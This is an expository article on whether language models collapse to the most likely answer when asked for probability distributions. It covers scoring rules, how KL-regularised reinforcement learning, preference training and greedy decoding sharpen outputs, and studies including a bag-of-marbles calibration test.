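# Do language models report the mode when asked for a probability distribution?

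## What "reporting the mode" means and how to get probabilities from a language model

A large language model writes text by computing a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, drawing one token from those probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating until the answer is complete. People now ask these models questions that nobody can answer with certainty, such as how many people a virus will infect, whether a bill will pass, or how a country's voters would split on a survey item. A good reply is a probability distribution, which gives each possible outcome its share of the probability. A reply is poor if it gives only the mode, the single most likely outcome, or puts nearly all the probability around it. Whether language models tend to give poor replies depends a good deal on what we mean by "reporting the mode" and how we get probabilities from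 the model.

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The probabilities it gives to continuations should approach how often each one follows similar text. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the standard definition of the probability of a whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Developers then post-train the base model by showing it examples of instructions with good responses and rewarding it for answers that people prefer or that a checker marks correct. Because the reward is for single answers, not distributions over answers, post-training can concentrate a model's answers on fewer options.

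### Four ways to get a probability

Suppose someone wants a model's probability that a bent coin will land heads. The most direct method is to ask the question and look up the probability the model gives to "heads" as its next token. But the model splits its probability among different wordings of the same outcome, such as "heads" and "the coin landed on heads", so one has to add up the probabilities of all the strings that mean the same thing. Wagner and Abend (2026) point out in *Express Your Doubts* that this doesn't work for a string like "probably heads", which doesn't belong wholly to either outcome.

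Token probabilities can also understate a model's uncertainty when it writes out its reasoning before answering. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had models grade pieces of text from 1 to 9 and recorded the probability of each score. On a scale converted to run from 0 to 1, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-4o had an average standard deviation of 0.103 when the model graded immediately and 0.039 when it first wrote a short explanation. The explanation follows one line of reasoning, and the token probabilities for the score reflect only the uncertainty that remains after it. Measuring the rest requires sampling many complete answers, each with its own reasoning.

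Companies also withhold token probabilities. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users reported an error message that reasoning models do not support these probabilities, although GPT-5.1 still returned some.

Outsiders can instead ask the same question a few hundred times and count the answers, which gives the sampled distribution. This takes one call per draw, and the result depends on the temperature, a setting that reshapes the token probabilities before each draw. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A 60/40 split stays the same at temperature 1, but becomes about 69/31 at temperature 0.5 and about 55/45 at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, so every answer is the same. If an experimenter samples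 at temperature 0 and finds that the model always gives the mode, the temperature setting explains the result.

In practice the copies are not quite identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the remaining variation to servers that process requests in batches. The batch size changes with load, which alters the rounding in the arithmetic. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that reasoning models are affected most, since a tiny difference in an early token can grow into a different chain of thought. This variation comes from the hardware and carries no information about how uncertain the model is. Users also cannot always choose the temperature. According to Braintrust, a software vendor, GPT-5.1 and later models in that series accept a temperature setting only when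 reasoning effort is set to "none".

The other two methods take the probability from the text itself. One can ask the model for a distribution ("give a probability for each outcome", or "give your 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles"), or for one answer and its confidence in that answer. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) use the second method in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. In their arithmetic example, the model is asked for 952 − 55 and writes 897 and then "61%". Their reason for asking the model to state its confidence is that token probabilities measure uncertainty about how to word a claim, while a user wants to know whether the claim is true. Confidence in one answer fixes the whole distribution only when there are two possible outcomes. If a model puts 70% on inflation of 3%, the other 30% could be at 2% or at 9%.

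### Three readings of the question

"Does the model report the mode?" can mean any of these:

1. The model names only the likeliest outcome. Asked about a coin with a 60% chance of heads, it writes "heads" and stops.

2. The model does state a distribution, but one that is too concentrated, such as "95% heads".

3. The model returns the likeliest of the forecasts that it might have written.

Greedy decoding does the last of these by definition, and this is the least worrying of the three. Suppose that a model, sampled many times, would write "60% heads" in 45% of its answers, "55% heads" in 30% and "70% heads" in 25%. Greedy decoding yields "60% heads" every time. That is the mode of the possible forecasts, but the forecast itself still gives tails a 40% chance. The reader loses the spread among the forecasts, which would have shown how settled the estimate was, but averaging them would only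 have moved the figure to 61%. An experiment by Lin and colleagues supports this. They trained GPT-3 to state its confidence, and used greedy decoding for both the answers and the stated confidence. Its percentages remained moderately calibrated on kinds of arithmetic that were not in that training.

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer because it picks the most probable token at each step. Suppose an answer can begin with A (probability 0.6) or B (0.4), and A has two equally likely continuations while B has only one. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces an answer with probability 0.3, though the answer starting with B has probability 0.4. This rarely matters when the forecast is one short number, but it can matter when the model writes a page of reasoning before the number.

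### What different scores reward

Giving only the mode is sometimes the right choice. If someone has to guess each toss of the earlier coin with a 60% chance of heads, guessing heads every time is right 60% of the time. Randomly guessing heads on 60% of tosses and tails on 40% is right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. People in experiments often guess in proportion like this, which makes them less accurate.

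A stated probability can be graded with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, coded 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Lower is better. If a coin has a 60% chance of heads, stating 0.6 gives an expected score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Always calling heads gets the most tosses right on average, but stating 1.0 for heads gives a worse expected score of 0.40, because it scores 0 on heads and 1 on tails. In general, if the true chance is p and the stated chance is q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term comes from the coin's randomness and doesn't depend on the forecast. The second is zero only when q equals p, so stating the true chance gives the best expected score.

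The third case is the guesser who randomises. If we read each call as a statement of certainty, the expected Brier score is 0.48, which is worse than always stating 1.0. If we instead collect a few hundred calls and use the share of heads as the forecast, the score is back to about 0.24. A sampled distribution can therefore be an excellent forecast even when every answer in it is a bad one.

The same logic applies to numerical answers. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) sets out which single number a forecaster should give under each score, and *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) applies the result to language models. In the second paper's example, a model must predict how many stars a reviewer gave a keyboard, and it assigns 30% probability to one star, 30% to three and 40% to five.

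| Score | Best answer | In the keyboard example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right or wrong) | the mode | 5 stars, right 40% of the time |
| Absolute error | the median | 3 stars, average error 1.4 (against 1.8 for answering 5) |
| Squared error | the mean | 3.2 stars, average squared error 2.76 (against 6.0 for answering 5) |
| Any proper scoring rule | the whole distribution | 30% one star, 30% three, 40% five |

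A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, is one whose expected value is best when the forecaster states the probabilities it holds. As Gneiting explains, the first row needs a qualification for a continuous quantity because the chance of hitting any exact value is zero. "Right" therefore has to mean "within some margin", and the best answer is the midpoint of the most probable interval of that width.

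Scoring forecasts with a measure that doesn't suit what they report can produce absurd rankings. Gneiting simulated a volatile asset price and compared a statistician, who knew the process and always forecast its true mean, with a pessimist, who forecast 0.05 every day. The pessimist had the lower absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97. The price had a long upper tail, so its median was less than half its mean, and forecasting the median minimizes expected absolute error. The statistician had the lower squared error, 5.07 to 7.61. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018) reports a similar result for epidemics, where a naive method beat model-based forecasts on absolute error, and attributes it to the model-based forecasts being optimal only for squared error.

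Gneiting quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who note that people asked simply to "predict" something, and not told what counts as a good prediction, may give a mean, a median or a mode without misunderstanding the question. A prompt that asks a language model for its "best guess" is ambiguous in the same way, so a modal answer is weak evidence that the model can't represent the alternatives.

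There is fair evidence that token probabilities contain the alternatives and that the usual way of producing an answer discards them. Lukasik and colleagues observe that taking the most likely text optimises for exact matches, whatever metric the user cares about. On a task that rates the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5, they replaced the greedy answer of Google's PaLM-2 models with a weighted mean of 16 samples. The typical error (root mean squared) fell from 1.078 to 1.028 for the smallest model and from 0.628 to 0.610 for the largest. In Wang and colleagues' tests, where a judge model had to pick the reply that people preferred, the mean of the judge's score distribution beat the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o graded one reply at a time without written reasoning, using the mean instead of the mode raised accuracy on one benchmark from 84% to 88%. Part of the gain came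 from breaking ties, since two replies often have the same modal score but different means.

These gains are mostly modest, and Lukasik and colleagues found that they shrank as models grew, sometimes because the larger models' probabilities were already more concentrated, which puts the mean close to the mode. *RELISH* (2026) also notes that drawing many samples takes extra computation. *Decoding-based Regression* (2025) warns that a model has a tiny chance of writing an extremely large number, and one such draw can badly distort an average. According to *TRACT* (2025), even the right summary can leave large errors if the model's training did not suit the score.

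### Scores for whole distributions

Calibration is usually the first thing to check in a model's stated probabilities. Lin and colleagues define a model as calibrated if, among all the answers to which it assigns probability p, a share p are correct. For example, events given a 70% probability should happen 70% of the time. An overconfident model states probabilities that are too extreme, or ranges that are too narrow, for how often it is right. A hedging model stays closer to 50%, or to an even split, than its information warrants.

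Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast informative. If half the coins in a bag land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, a forecaster who says 50% for every toss is perfectly calibrated, since half of all tosses come up heads, and has an expected Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who can tell the coins apart and says 90% or 10% accordingly is also calibrated, but has a better expected score of 0.09, because the Brier score rewards informative forecasts as well as calibrated ones.

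For numerical quantities, the counterpart is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It is the squared difference between the stated probability that the quantity falls at or below a threshold and what happened (1 if it did, 0 if it didn't), added up over all possible thresholds. Lower scores are better. If a model gives a single number with no spread, its CRPS equals its absolute error, so researchers can score single numbers and full distributions on the same scale.

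Coverage, a cruder measure, is the share of stated ranges that contain the true value. A model's 90% ranges should contain the true value 90% of the time, and if they contain it only 50% of the time, they are too narrow. But a model could reach any coverage target with ranges too wide to be useful, so coverage needs to be read alongside a measure of width.

When the true distribution is known, as with dice or a completed survey, researchers can compare the model's distribution with it directly. The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Turning "100% heads" into "60% heads" means moving 0.4 of the probability by one step, which gives a distance of 0.4. On a five-point scale of agreement, moving 0.4 of the probability to a neighbouring answer also gives a distance of 0.4, but moving it from one end of the scale to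 the other gives 1.6 because it moves four steps.

### Wagner and Abend's argument for explicit reports

Much of the research on whether models are overconfident compares token probabilities or sampled answers with real frequencies. Wagner and Abend think much of this work is based on a confusion, and they distinguish three distributions to show this.

The completion distribution describes how text continues. After "The coin landed on", a base model's probabilities should match what people write, which is a skewed record of the world. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models lean toward describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. The response distribution describes which answers a model gives when instructed to answer. The event distribution describes how likely the outcomes are, which is usually what a person wants from a forecast.

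The right probabilities for a completion can differ from those for a response. A model continuing the text "The keys to the cabinet" should produce "are" and "is" about as often as writers use each. If it is asked which next word is most likely, however, it should answer "are" every time. An earlier study by Hu and Levy treated the two sets of probabilities as if they should agree, but Wagner and Abend reply that a gap between them is not a defect in the model.

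Their main argument concerns outcomes that the model has not observed. Suppose someone must call a coin toss without seeing it. The frequency of their calls will match the coin only if they estimate its bias correctly and randomise their calls in proportion to that estimate. Randomising is irrational for anyone who wants to be right, as the 52% above shows, so a good predictor should put all of its probability on the mode. When researchers find that a post-trained model gives its most common answer 95% of the time and is correct 70% of the time, Wagner and Abend see no calibration failure, because in their view the two distributions "were never supposed to coincide".

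Asking for the probability itself removes the conflict. The accurate answer to "how likely is heads?" is "60%", so an accurate model would always give that answer. Wagner and Abend call this second-order prediction because the model predicts a distribution rather than an outcome. They hold that, of the uses they consider, only this one has the probabilities of events as its goal. They apply the same reasoning to opinions. If a tenth of the public thinks the Earth is flat, a model that asserts a flat Earth in a tenth of its conversations misleads those users, and it would serve everyone better to describe the split in every conversation.

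They allow some exceptions. Sampled responses match events when the speaker in the text has seen each outcome and reports it faithfully, and a base model trained only on complete and unbiased reports would have the right probabilities. Neither is common outside toy settings. They also concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, though better than token probabilities in at least one comparison. Nor, they concede, can anyone list every possible short story and its probability. They regard these as shortcomings of a model's knowledge or reasoning, which better training can fix, whereas correcting token probabilities would mean changing the training data or the training objective.

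The argument is convincing about what a series of single answers can show, but less so when the prompt explicitly asks for a random draw. The prompts in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) tell the model to produce tokens with probabilities that match the values in the text, as experiments with bags of marbles require. Wagner and Abend would have the model write out the probabilities in such cases too. That is sensible advice for a user, but a model that gives the mode every time has still failed to follow its instructions.

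Token probabilities are not always less accurate than stated ones. Lin and colleagues compared the two on two sets of arithmetic questions, using the Brier score multiplied by 100, where lower is better. On questions with several correct answers, the stated probabilities scored 22.0 and the token probabilities 37.4. On multiplication and division, the token probabilities scored 10.4 and the stated ones 15.5. The token probabilities came from the base GPT-3 model, and Wagner and Abend's argument is mainly about models trained to respond, so the result doesn't refute them. It does suggest that what a probability is meant to measure doesn't determine how accurate it is.

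A model can also put too much probability on the mode when it reports a distribution explicitly. If it writes "95% heads" for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, it has made a second-order prediction, but that prediction is still too concentrated on heads. Wagner and Abend are confident that training can fix this, but whether it does depends on what the training rewards. A proper scoring rule would favour "60%", while a grader who likes confident answers might well prefer "95%".

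## How training and greedy decoding concentrate answers on the most likely one

Much of post-training is reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, a grader gives it a number called the reward, and training makes answers with above-average rewards more probable. The grader may be a program that checks the answer against a known result, or a second network, called a reward model, that predicts which answers people would prefer. Both score one answer at a time, which can push the model's sampled answers toward a single option.

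### Rewards for being right

A model rewarded 1 for a correct call and 0 for a wrong one does best on the earlier 60/40 coin by calling heads every time. If it calls heads with probability q, its expected reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), or 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest when q = 1. With more outcomes, the expected reward is still an average of each outcome's chance of being right, weighted by how often the model calls it, so it is highest when all the weight is on the mode. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) makes the same point about whole texts: if a single text has the highest reward, the optimal model produces only that text. This happens even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

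Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, studied how training gets there. In their simplified setting the model has one adjustable score per outcome, a standard formula (the softmax) turns the scores into probabilities, and training moves the scores in whatever direction raises expected reward fastest. For any two outcomes i and j, they show that

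rate of change of log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Here p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average reward. Because p multiplies a, an already common answer gains faster than an equally good but rare one.

If every outcome earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the formula gives no drift, so Sinha and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that collapse is unavoidable even when rewards are equal. The probabilities of two equally good answers drift apart only while the model still gives worse ones. Suppose answers A and B are both correct and have probabilities of 30% and 20%, while the other 50% goes to a wrong answer. A and B each have an advantage of 0.5, so A pulls ahead at a rate of 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05. Solving the equations shows that the split between A and B goes from 60/40 to about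 73/27 when the wrong answer is down to 5%, and to about 83/17 when it is down to 1%. The drift continues ever more slowly after that, so training that stops early can preserve a good deal of variety.

Their remedy is to divide each reward by the current probability of the outcome that earned it. The probabilities then become proportional to the rewards. For our coin, where calling heads earns 0.6 on average and calling tails 0.4, the model would end up calling heads 60% of the time. In a test on a grid with four equally good regions, ordinary training settled on one, while the modified version found all four.

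### A charge for moving away from the starting model

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the model close to its starting point. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π/π₀) over the trained model's answers, where π is the trained model's probability for an answer and π₀ is the starting model's. Training then maximises the average reward minus this penalty, so a smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point to gain reward.

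To find the optimum, imagine shifting a sliver of probability from one answer to another. At the best possible π, no such shift can bring a net gain, which means that r − β log(π/π₀) must be the same for every answer, where r is the answer's reward. Solving for π gives

π(answer) = π₀(answer) × exp(r / β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. It follows that training multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(reward gap / β). For a model that starts at 60% heads and 40% tails, with a reward gap of 0.2 and β = 0.1, the odds go from 1.5 to 1.5 × e², or about 11. The model now calls heads 92% of the time.

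In RLHF, the reward comes from people's choices between pairs of answers. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what happens when the raters disagree. Reward models usually assume that the share of raters who prefer one answer to another is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), known as the Bradley–Terry model. If 80% of raters prefer the first answer, the fitted reward gap is therefore log(0.8/0.2), or log 4. Putting this into the formula above gives a simple result for two answers:

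π(answer) ∝ π₀(answer) × p^(1/β)

where p is the share of raters who prefer that answer. The same optimum applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that learns from the pairs without training a separate reward model. According to Slocum and colleagues, β typically lies between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the raters' split to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that has no preference of its own, an 80/20 split among raters becomes 99.9999% for the majority's answer.

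The table shows how often an optimally trained model would give the favoured answer. In the first column of results, the model starts at 60/40 and is rewarded for calling the coin correctly. In the other two, the model starts at 50/50.

| β | Reward for correct calls | Raters split 60/40 | Raters split 80/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 98% | 99.9999% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

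Some of this magnification may be useful. Raters disagree on about 37% of the pairs in one widely used preference dataset, and Slocum and colleagues note that researchers attribute much of that disagreement to random error. A model that favors the majority's choice filters out such errors. But when raters disagree because they hold different opinions, it filters out the minority's opinion too.

They also checked whether preference training hurts calibration. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO and measured the token probabilities it gave to options A to D on two multiple-choice benchmarks. The trained model was less well calibrated than the starting model. They then split the KL penalty into two parts, one rewarding variety and one rewarding closeness to the starting model, and gave more weight to variety. The resulting model was better calibrated than the starting model,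 with accuracy similar to the DPO model's. In their theory, a variety weight of 1 reproduces the raters' split exactly, but smaller weights worked best in practice because text quality fell as variety rose.

### Raters' taste for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the problem to the raters. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters reward familiarity, an answer's reward is its true usefulness plus a bonus for being typical. Zhang and colleagues set this bonus at α log π₀, where π₀ is now the base model's probability for the answer, because a base model learns what text usually looks like.

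Putting that reward into the KL formula multiplies π₀ by exp(α log π₀ / β), which is just π₀ raised to the power α/β. The optimum becomes

π(answer) ∝ π₀(answer)^γ × exp(true usefulness / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, so among equally useful answers, training only sharpens the base model's distribution. If the base model splits 60/40 between two such answers, γ = 3 changes the split to about 77/23 (the ratio of 0.6³ to 0.4³), and γ = 5 changes it to about 88/12. With β = 0.1, α only has to be 0.2 for γ = 3 and 0.4 for γ = 5.

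*Verbalized Sampling* draws its evidence from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the response that a base model gave higher probability tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, and moving from one standard deviation below average typicality to one above raised a response's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points. But even when two responses were rated equally correct, the more typical one may have been clearer or more complete, and a rater who preferred it for that reason would show no bias.

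The study is better evidence that the bias exists than of how much it sharpens the distribution. Its regression used the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula needs the log-probability of the whole response. For two responses of 100 tokens each, the estimated α of 0.57 must therefore be divided by 100, and at β = 0.1 the formula then gives a power of about 1.06. Without that division, the power would be 6.7. The larger figure could apply to a one-token answer such as "heads", but only if raters' preferences between full responses also hold for single words.

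A second test in the same paper provides weaker evidence. Across four preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred response a higher probability in roughly 52% to 62% of pairs. The responses in this test weren't matched for correctness, so differences in quality could explain some of the agreement, and GPT-4 chose the preferred responses in one of the datasets.

These mechanisms can also favour different answers. A reward for correct predictions favours the most likely outcome, whereas typicality bias favours the answer most common in text. A base model that favours green as the colour of bananas would do so more strongly if its raters rewarded only familiar phrasing.

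### Does the KL penalty prevent collapse?

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a short proof that the trained model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution" if the starting model gives every answer some probability, because π₀ × exp(r/β) is then above zero for every answer. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues start from the same formula and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They consider two answers to which the starting model gives equal probability, with a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value. After training, the answer with the higher reward is about 10⁴³ times as probable as the other.

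Both results are correct, but the first uses "collapse" in a sense that matters little in practice. The penalty keeps every answer possible, but all except one can still be too unlikely to appear in a realistic sample. Even in the milder case of the 80/20 raters at β = 0.1, a sample of 300 answers would have about a 0.03% chance of including the minority's answer.

A stronger penalty keeps more of the alternatives, but in a small simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, a high β left more probability on bad answers as well as spreading it over more of the good ones. Changing the type of penalty does not guarantee that alternatives survive. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) criticise the usual "reverse" KL divergence as mode-seeking and turn to other divergences. GX-Chen and colleagues analysed the "forward" version, which averages over the starting model's answers instead of the trained model's.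 Depending on β and the rewards, either version can have an optimum with one peak or with several.

When two answers earn the same reward, the exponential factors cancel, and the optimum keeps the starting model's odds at any β. The drift that Sinha and colleagues describe comes from a formula for expected reward alone; with a penalty, the optimum restores the starting odds. Equal rewards are typical of mathematics problems with several valid solutions, but not of forecasts, where the likelier outcome earns more on average.

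*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when answers are either right or wrong, the ideal is the starting model's distribution restricted to the right answers. A real network can only approximate this distribution. Even when right answers earn equal rewards, a weak penalty for departing from the starting model (a small β) can pull the network further from that ideal, because any gain in accuracy outweighs closeness to the starting model.

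For example, suppose the starting model is right half the time and spreads that half evenly over 50 correct answers. After training, one version still uses all 50 but is wrong 1% of the time, while another always gives the same correct answer. Their divergences from the starting model are about 0.64 and 4.6. The varied version has the higher total when β = 0.01 (0.984 to 0.954), but the repetitive one does when β = 0.001 (0.995 to 0.989).

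### Where training loses diversity

These formulas describe what training would produce if it reached the optimum. To see what happens in practice, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested the open Olmo 3 models after each training stage. They gave each model prompts from 15 tasks, drew 16 answers per prompt, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

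Two of the model lines, Think and Instruct, go through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example responses, then DPO, and then reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check. A third line, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table gives the change at each stage as a share of the base model's diversity.

| Stage | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
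|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62% | −38% | none |
| DPO | −4% | −23% | none |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% | −7% |
| Diversity retained | 38% | 34% | 93% |

The largest losses of variety come from supervised fine-tuning, which involves no reward. It uses a proper scoring rule (the logarithm of the probability given to each token in the example), so its optimum is to copy the distribution of the examples, whatever that is. Think learned from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, and Karouzos and colleagues attribute its early loss of variety to the similarity of those examples. The Instruct line continued from the fine-tuned Think model with examples from more sources and regained some variety, but DPO then removed much of it.

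The reinforcement learning stage had no KL penalty, yet on average it changed diversity little. But on a set of grade-school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning reduced Instruct's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. The theory of the optimum is therefore a poor guide to how much diversity a given training run will remove.

Some of the lost diversity came from wrong answers, so losing it was an improvement. When the researchers counted only correct answers, about 83% of the loss remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of short programming tasks. On the mathematics problems, the RL-Zero models were right on the first try 49% to 61% of the time, compared with 93% for the finished Think model.

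They also had the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning first. Accuracy fell, but the answers were no more varied in meaning. Reasoning can narrow the token probabilities for a final score, as it did for the judge models described earlier, but these models' complete answers were similar to one another even without it.

### Models that are too diverse

Fine-tuning can also leave a model's answers more varied than they should be. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures this with the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. For our coin, the target is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A model that says "heads" 90% of the time has a collision probability of 0.82, about 1.6 times the target. A ratio above 1 indicates mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 indicates that the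 answers are too varied.

The researchers tested four small instruction-tuned models. On three large opinion surveys, three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to 1. On a programming task, where the researchers compared the programs' structure instead of looking for exact matches, the two Gemma models were too repetitive and the two Qwen models too diverse. Further fine-tuning on human answers moved all four toward the human level, whether they started above or below it. About 3,000 examples were enough to bring every model within 10% of the human level on every survey. Fewer examples could make a model worse. The model that had started close to the human level went to a ratio of 2.2 on one survey before it recovered.

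Their derivation shows why a fine-tuned model can be either too diverse or not diverse enough. If many copies of a model are fine-tuned on different random samples of the data, differences between the copies always raise their average collision probability, and so does the square of their shared error. A third term is positive if the shared error adds probability to answers that are common in the target distribution, and negative if it takes probability away from them. If this term is negative and outweighs the other two, the copies are too diverse on average. The researchers also prove that the gap between the model's collision probability and the target's is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model, so a model that learns the target well enough must also have about the right diversity.

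A model needs the right amount of variety to match a distribution, but that isn't enough. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a model that says "heads" 40% of the time has the same collision probability as the coin, 0.52, but the wrong mode.

### What greedy decoding discards

Training sets the probabilities of a model's possible answers, and the decoding method determines how much of that distribution a user sees. Suppose that a model, asked how likely a bill is to pass, writes "70%" with probability 0.40, "30%" with probability 0.35 and "60%" with probability 0.25. Greedy decoding returns 70% every time, while the mean of many samples is 0.40 × 70 + 0.35 × 30 + 0.25 × 60 = 53.5%. Averaging barely matters when the possible forecasts lie close together, as in the earlier example. Here they are far apart, and a user who sees only "70%" can't tell that the model would answer "30%" in about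 a third of samples.

The mean is not always the better forecast. The number closer to the true chance has the better expected Brier score, so 70% is the better forecast if that chance is above about 62%. Greedy decoding also has no inherent bias toward extreme forecasts. If a model writes "50%" with probability 0.4, "80%" with 0.3 and "90%" with 0.3, the greedy answer is 50%, which is more cautious than the mean of 71%.

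Decoding can add to the sharpening from training. For a one-token answer, a temperature of T has the same effect as typicality bias with γ = 1/T. Sampling at a temperature of one third turns 60/40 into 77/23, just as γ = 3 does. In principle a temperature of 3 would reverse the effect, but this fails in longer text because the higher temperature makes nonsense tokens more likely at every step. Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model for two-sentence stories about a doctor. At normal settings it kept giving the doctor the same name. At a temperature of 1.4 the names varied more, but some stories turned into code fragments and non-words.

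Wang and colleagues' study of judge models shows how much information the mode can discard. When GPT-4o scored two replies separately from 1 to 9, without written reasoning, the two replies had the same most probable score in 17% of comparisons. In 72% of those ties, the reply with the higher mean score was the one people preferred. For a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, 35% of comparisons were ties, and the mean picked the preferred reply in 69% of them. Using the mean instead of the mode also lowered the squared error, which here is the same as the Brier score, from 0.118 to 0.102 for GPT-4o and from 0.192 to 0.155 for Llama.

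Written reasoning reduced the benefit of using the mean instead of the mode. In the tests where a judge scored replies one at a time, leaving out the reasoning raised average accuracy by 6.5 percentage points when the researchers used the mean, but by only 1.4 points when they used the mode. The researchers also found narrower score distributions after reasoning, which fits this result. However, when the judge had to name the better of two replies directly, the smaller models generally did better with reasoning.

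### From sampled answers to stated distributions

Nearly all of this evidence is about sampled answers. Slocum and colleagues measured calibration from the token probabilities of multiple-choice options, Karouzos and colleagues compared repeated answers to the same prompt, and Skobelev and colleagues measured how often two answers match. These results don't imply that a model with collapsed answers will also state distributions that are too narrow.

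Wagner and Abend's argument implies that a model that calls heads on every toss can still answer "60%" when asked for the probability. An appendix to *Verbalized Sampling* proves more generally that even a model that always returns the same text for a given prompt can, if the prompt asks for a distribution, list answers with probabilities that match the base model's. The proof shows only that such a reply is possible, not how accurate the stated probabilities will be.

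We can predict how training changes stated probabilities by applying the formulas to the forecasts themselves. Suppose the reward is the negative Brier score, so higher is better. For a coin with a 60% chance of heads, writing "60%" gets an average reward 0.1225 higher than writing "95%". If the starting model finds the two equally probable and β is 0.01, then at the optimum "60%" is about 200,000 times as likely as "95%", so training concentrates the model's answers on the correct forecast.

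Other rewards have different effects. If the grader checks only whether the forecast was on the right side of 50%, "60%" and "95%" receive the same reward, and the optimum leaves their relative odds unchanged. If a reward model scores confident wording higher, the same mechanism pushes the model toward "95%". Typicality bias would favour the percentage most common in similar text, which could just as easily be too cautious as too bold.

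## Marbles and dice: drawing from a known distribution

When a prompt gives the right distribution, a wrong answer can't be blamed on missing knowledge. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, by Charles Lovering and colleagues at the AI company Kensho and elsewhere, uses prompts like this. In one problem, a bag holds 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the model has to supply the colour of the marble Tommy grabs without looking. The right probability for red is 99/197, or 50.3%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

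### Twelve models and a bag of marbles

The researchers generated 165,000 such problems by varying the numbers, the colours and their order. They read each model's token probabilities directly, added together those for variants such as "red" and "Red", and measured the Wasserstein distance from the result to the correct distribution. Their version of the distance is 1.41 times the one described earlier, so moving 0.4 of the probability from one colour to the other gives a distance of 0.57.

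| Model or simple rule | Distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| *Rule: 70% on the likelier colour* | 0.15 |
| *Rule: random probabilities* | 0.27 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-27B | 0.40 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.42 |
| *Rule: 100% on the likelier colour* | 0.47 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.48 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.49 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1, Gemma-2-9B | 0.50 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.51 |
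| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.55 |
| *Rule: 100% on whichever colour comes first* | 0.71 |

The random rule that beats the models avoids extreme probabilities, because it puts two random numbers between 0 and 1 through a softmax, which can never give a colour more than 73%. A more extreme version, which puts nearly all the probability on a randomly chosen colour, scored 0.71. The likelier colour's true share averaged about 67%, so any rule that stays away from 0% and 100% does fairly well. The models lose mainly because they give probabilities too close to 0% or 100%.

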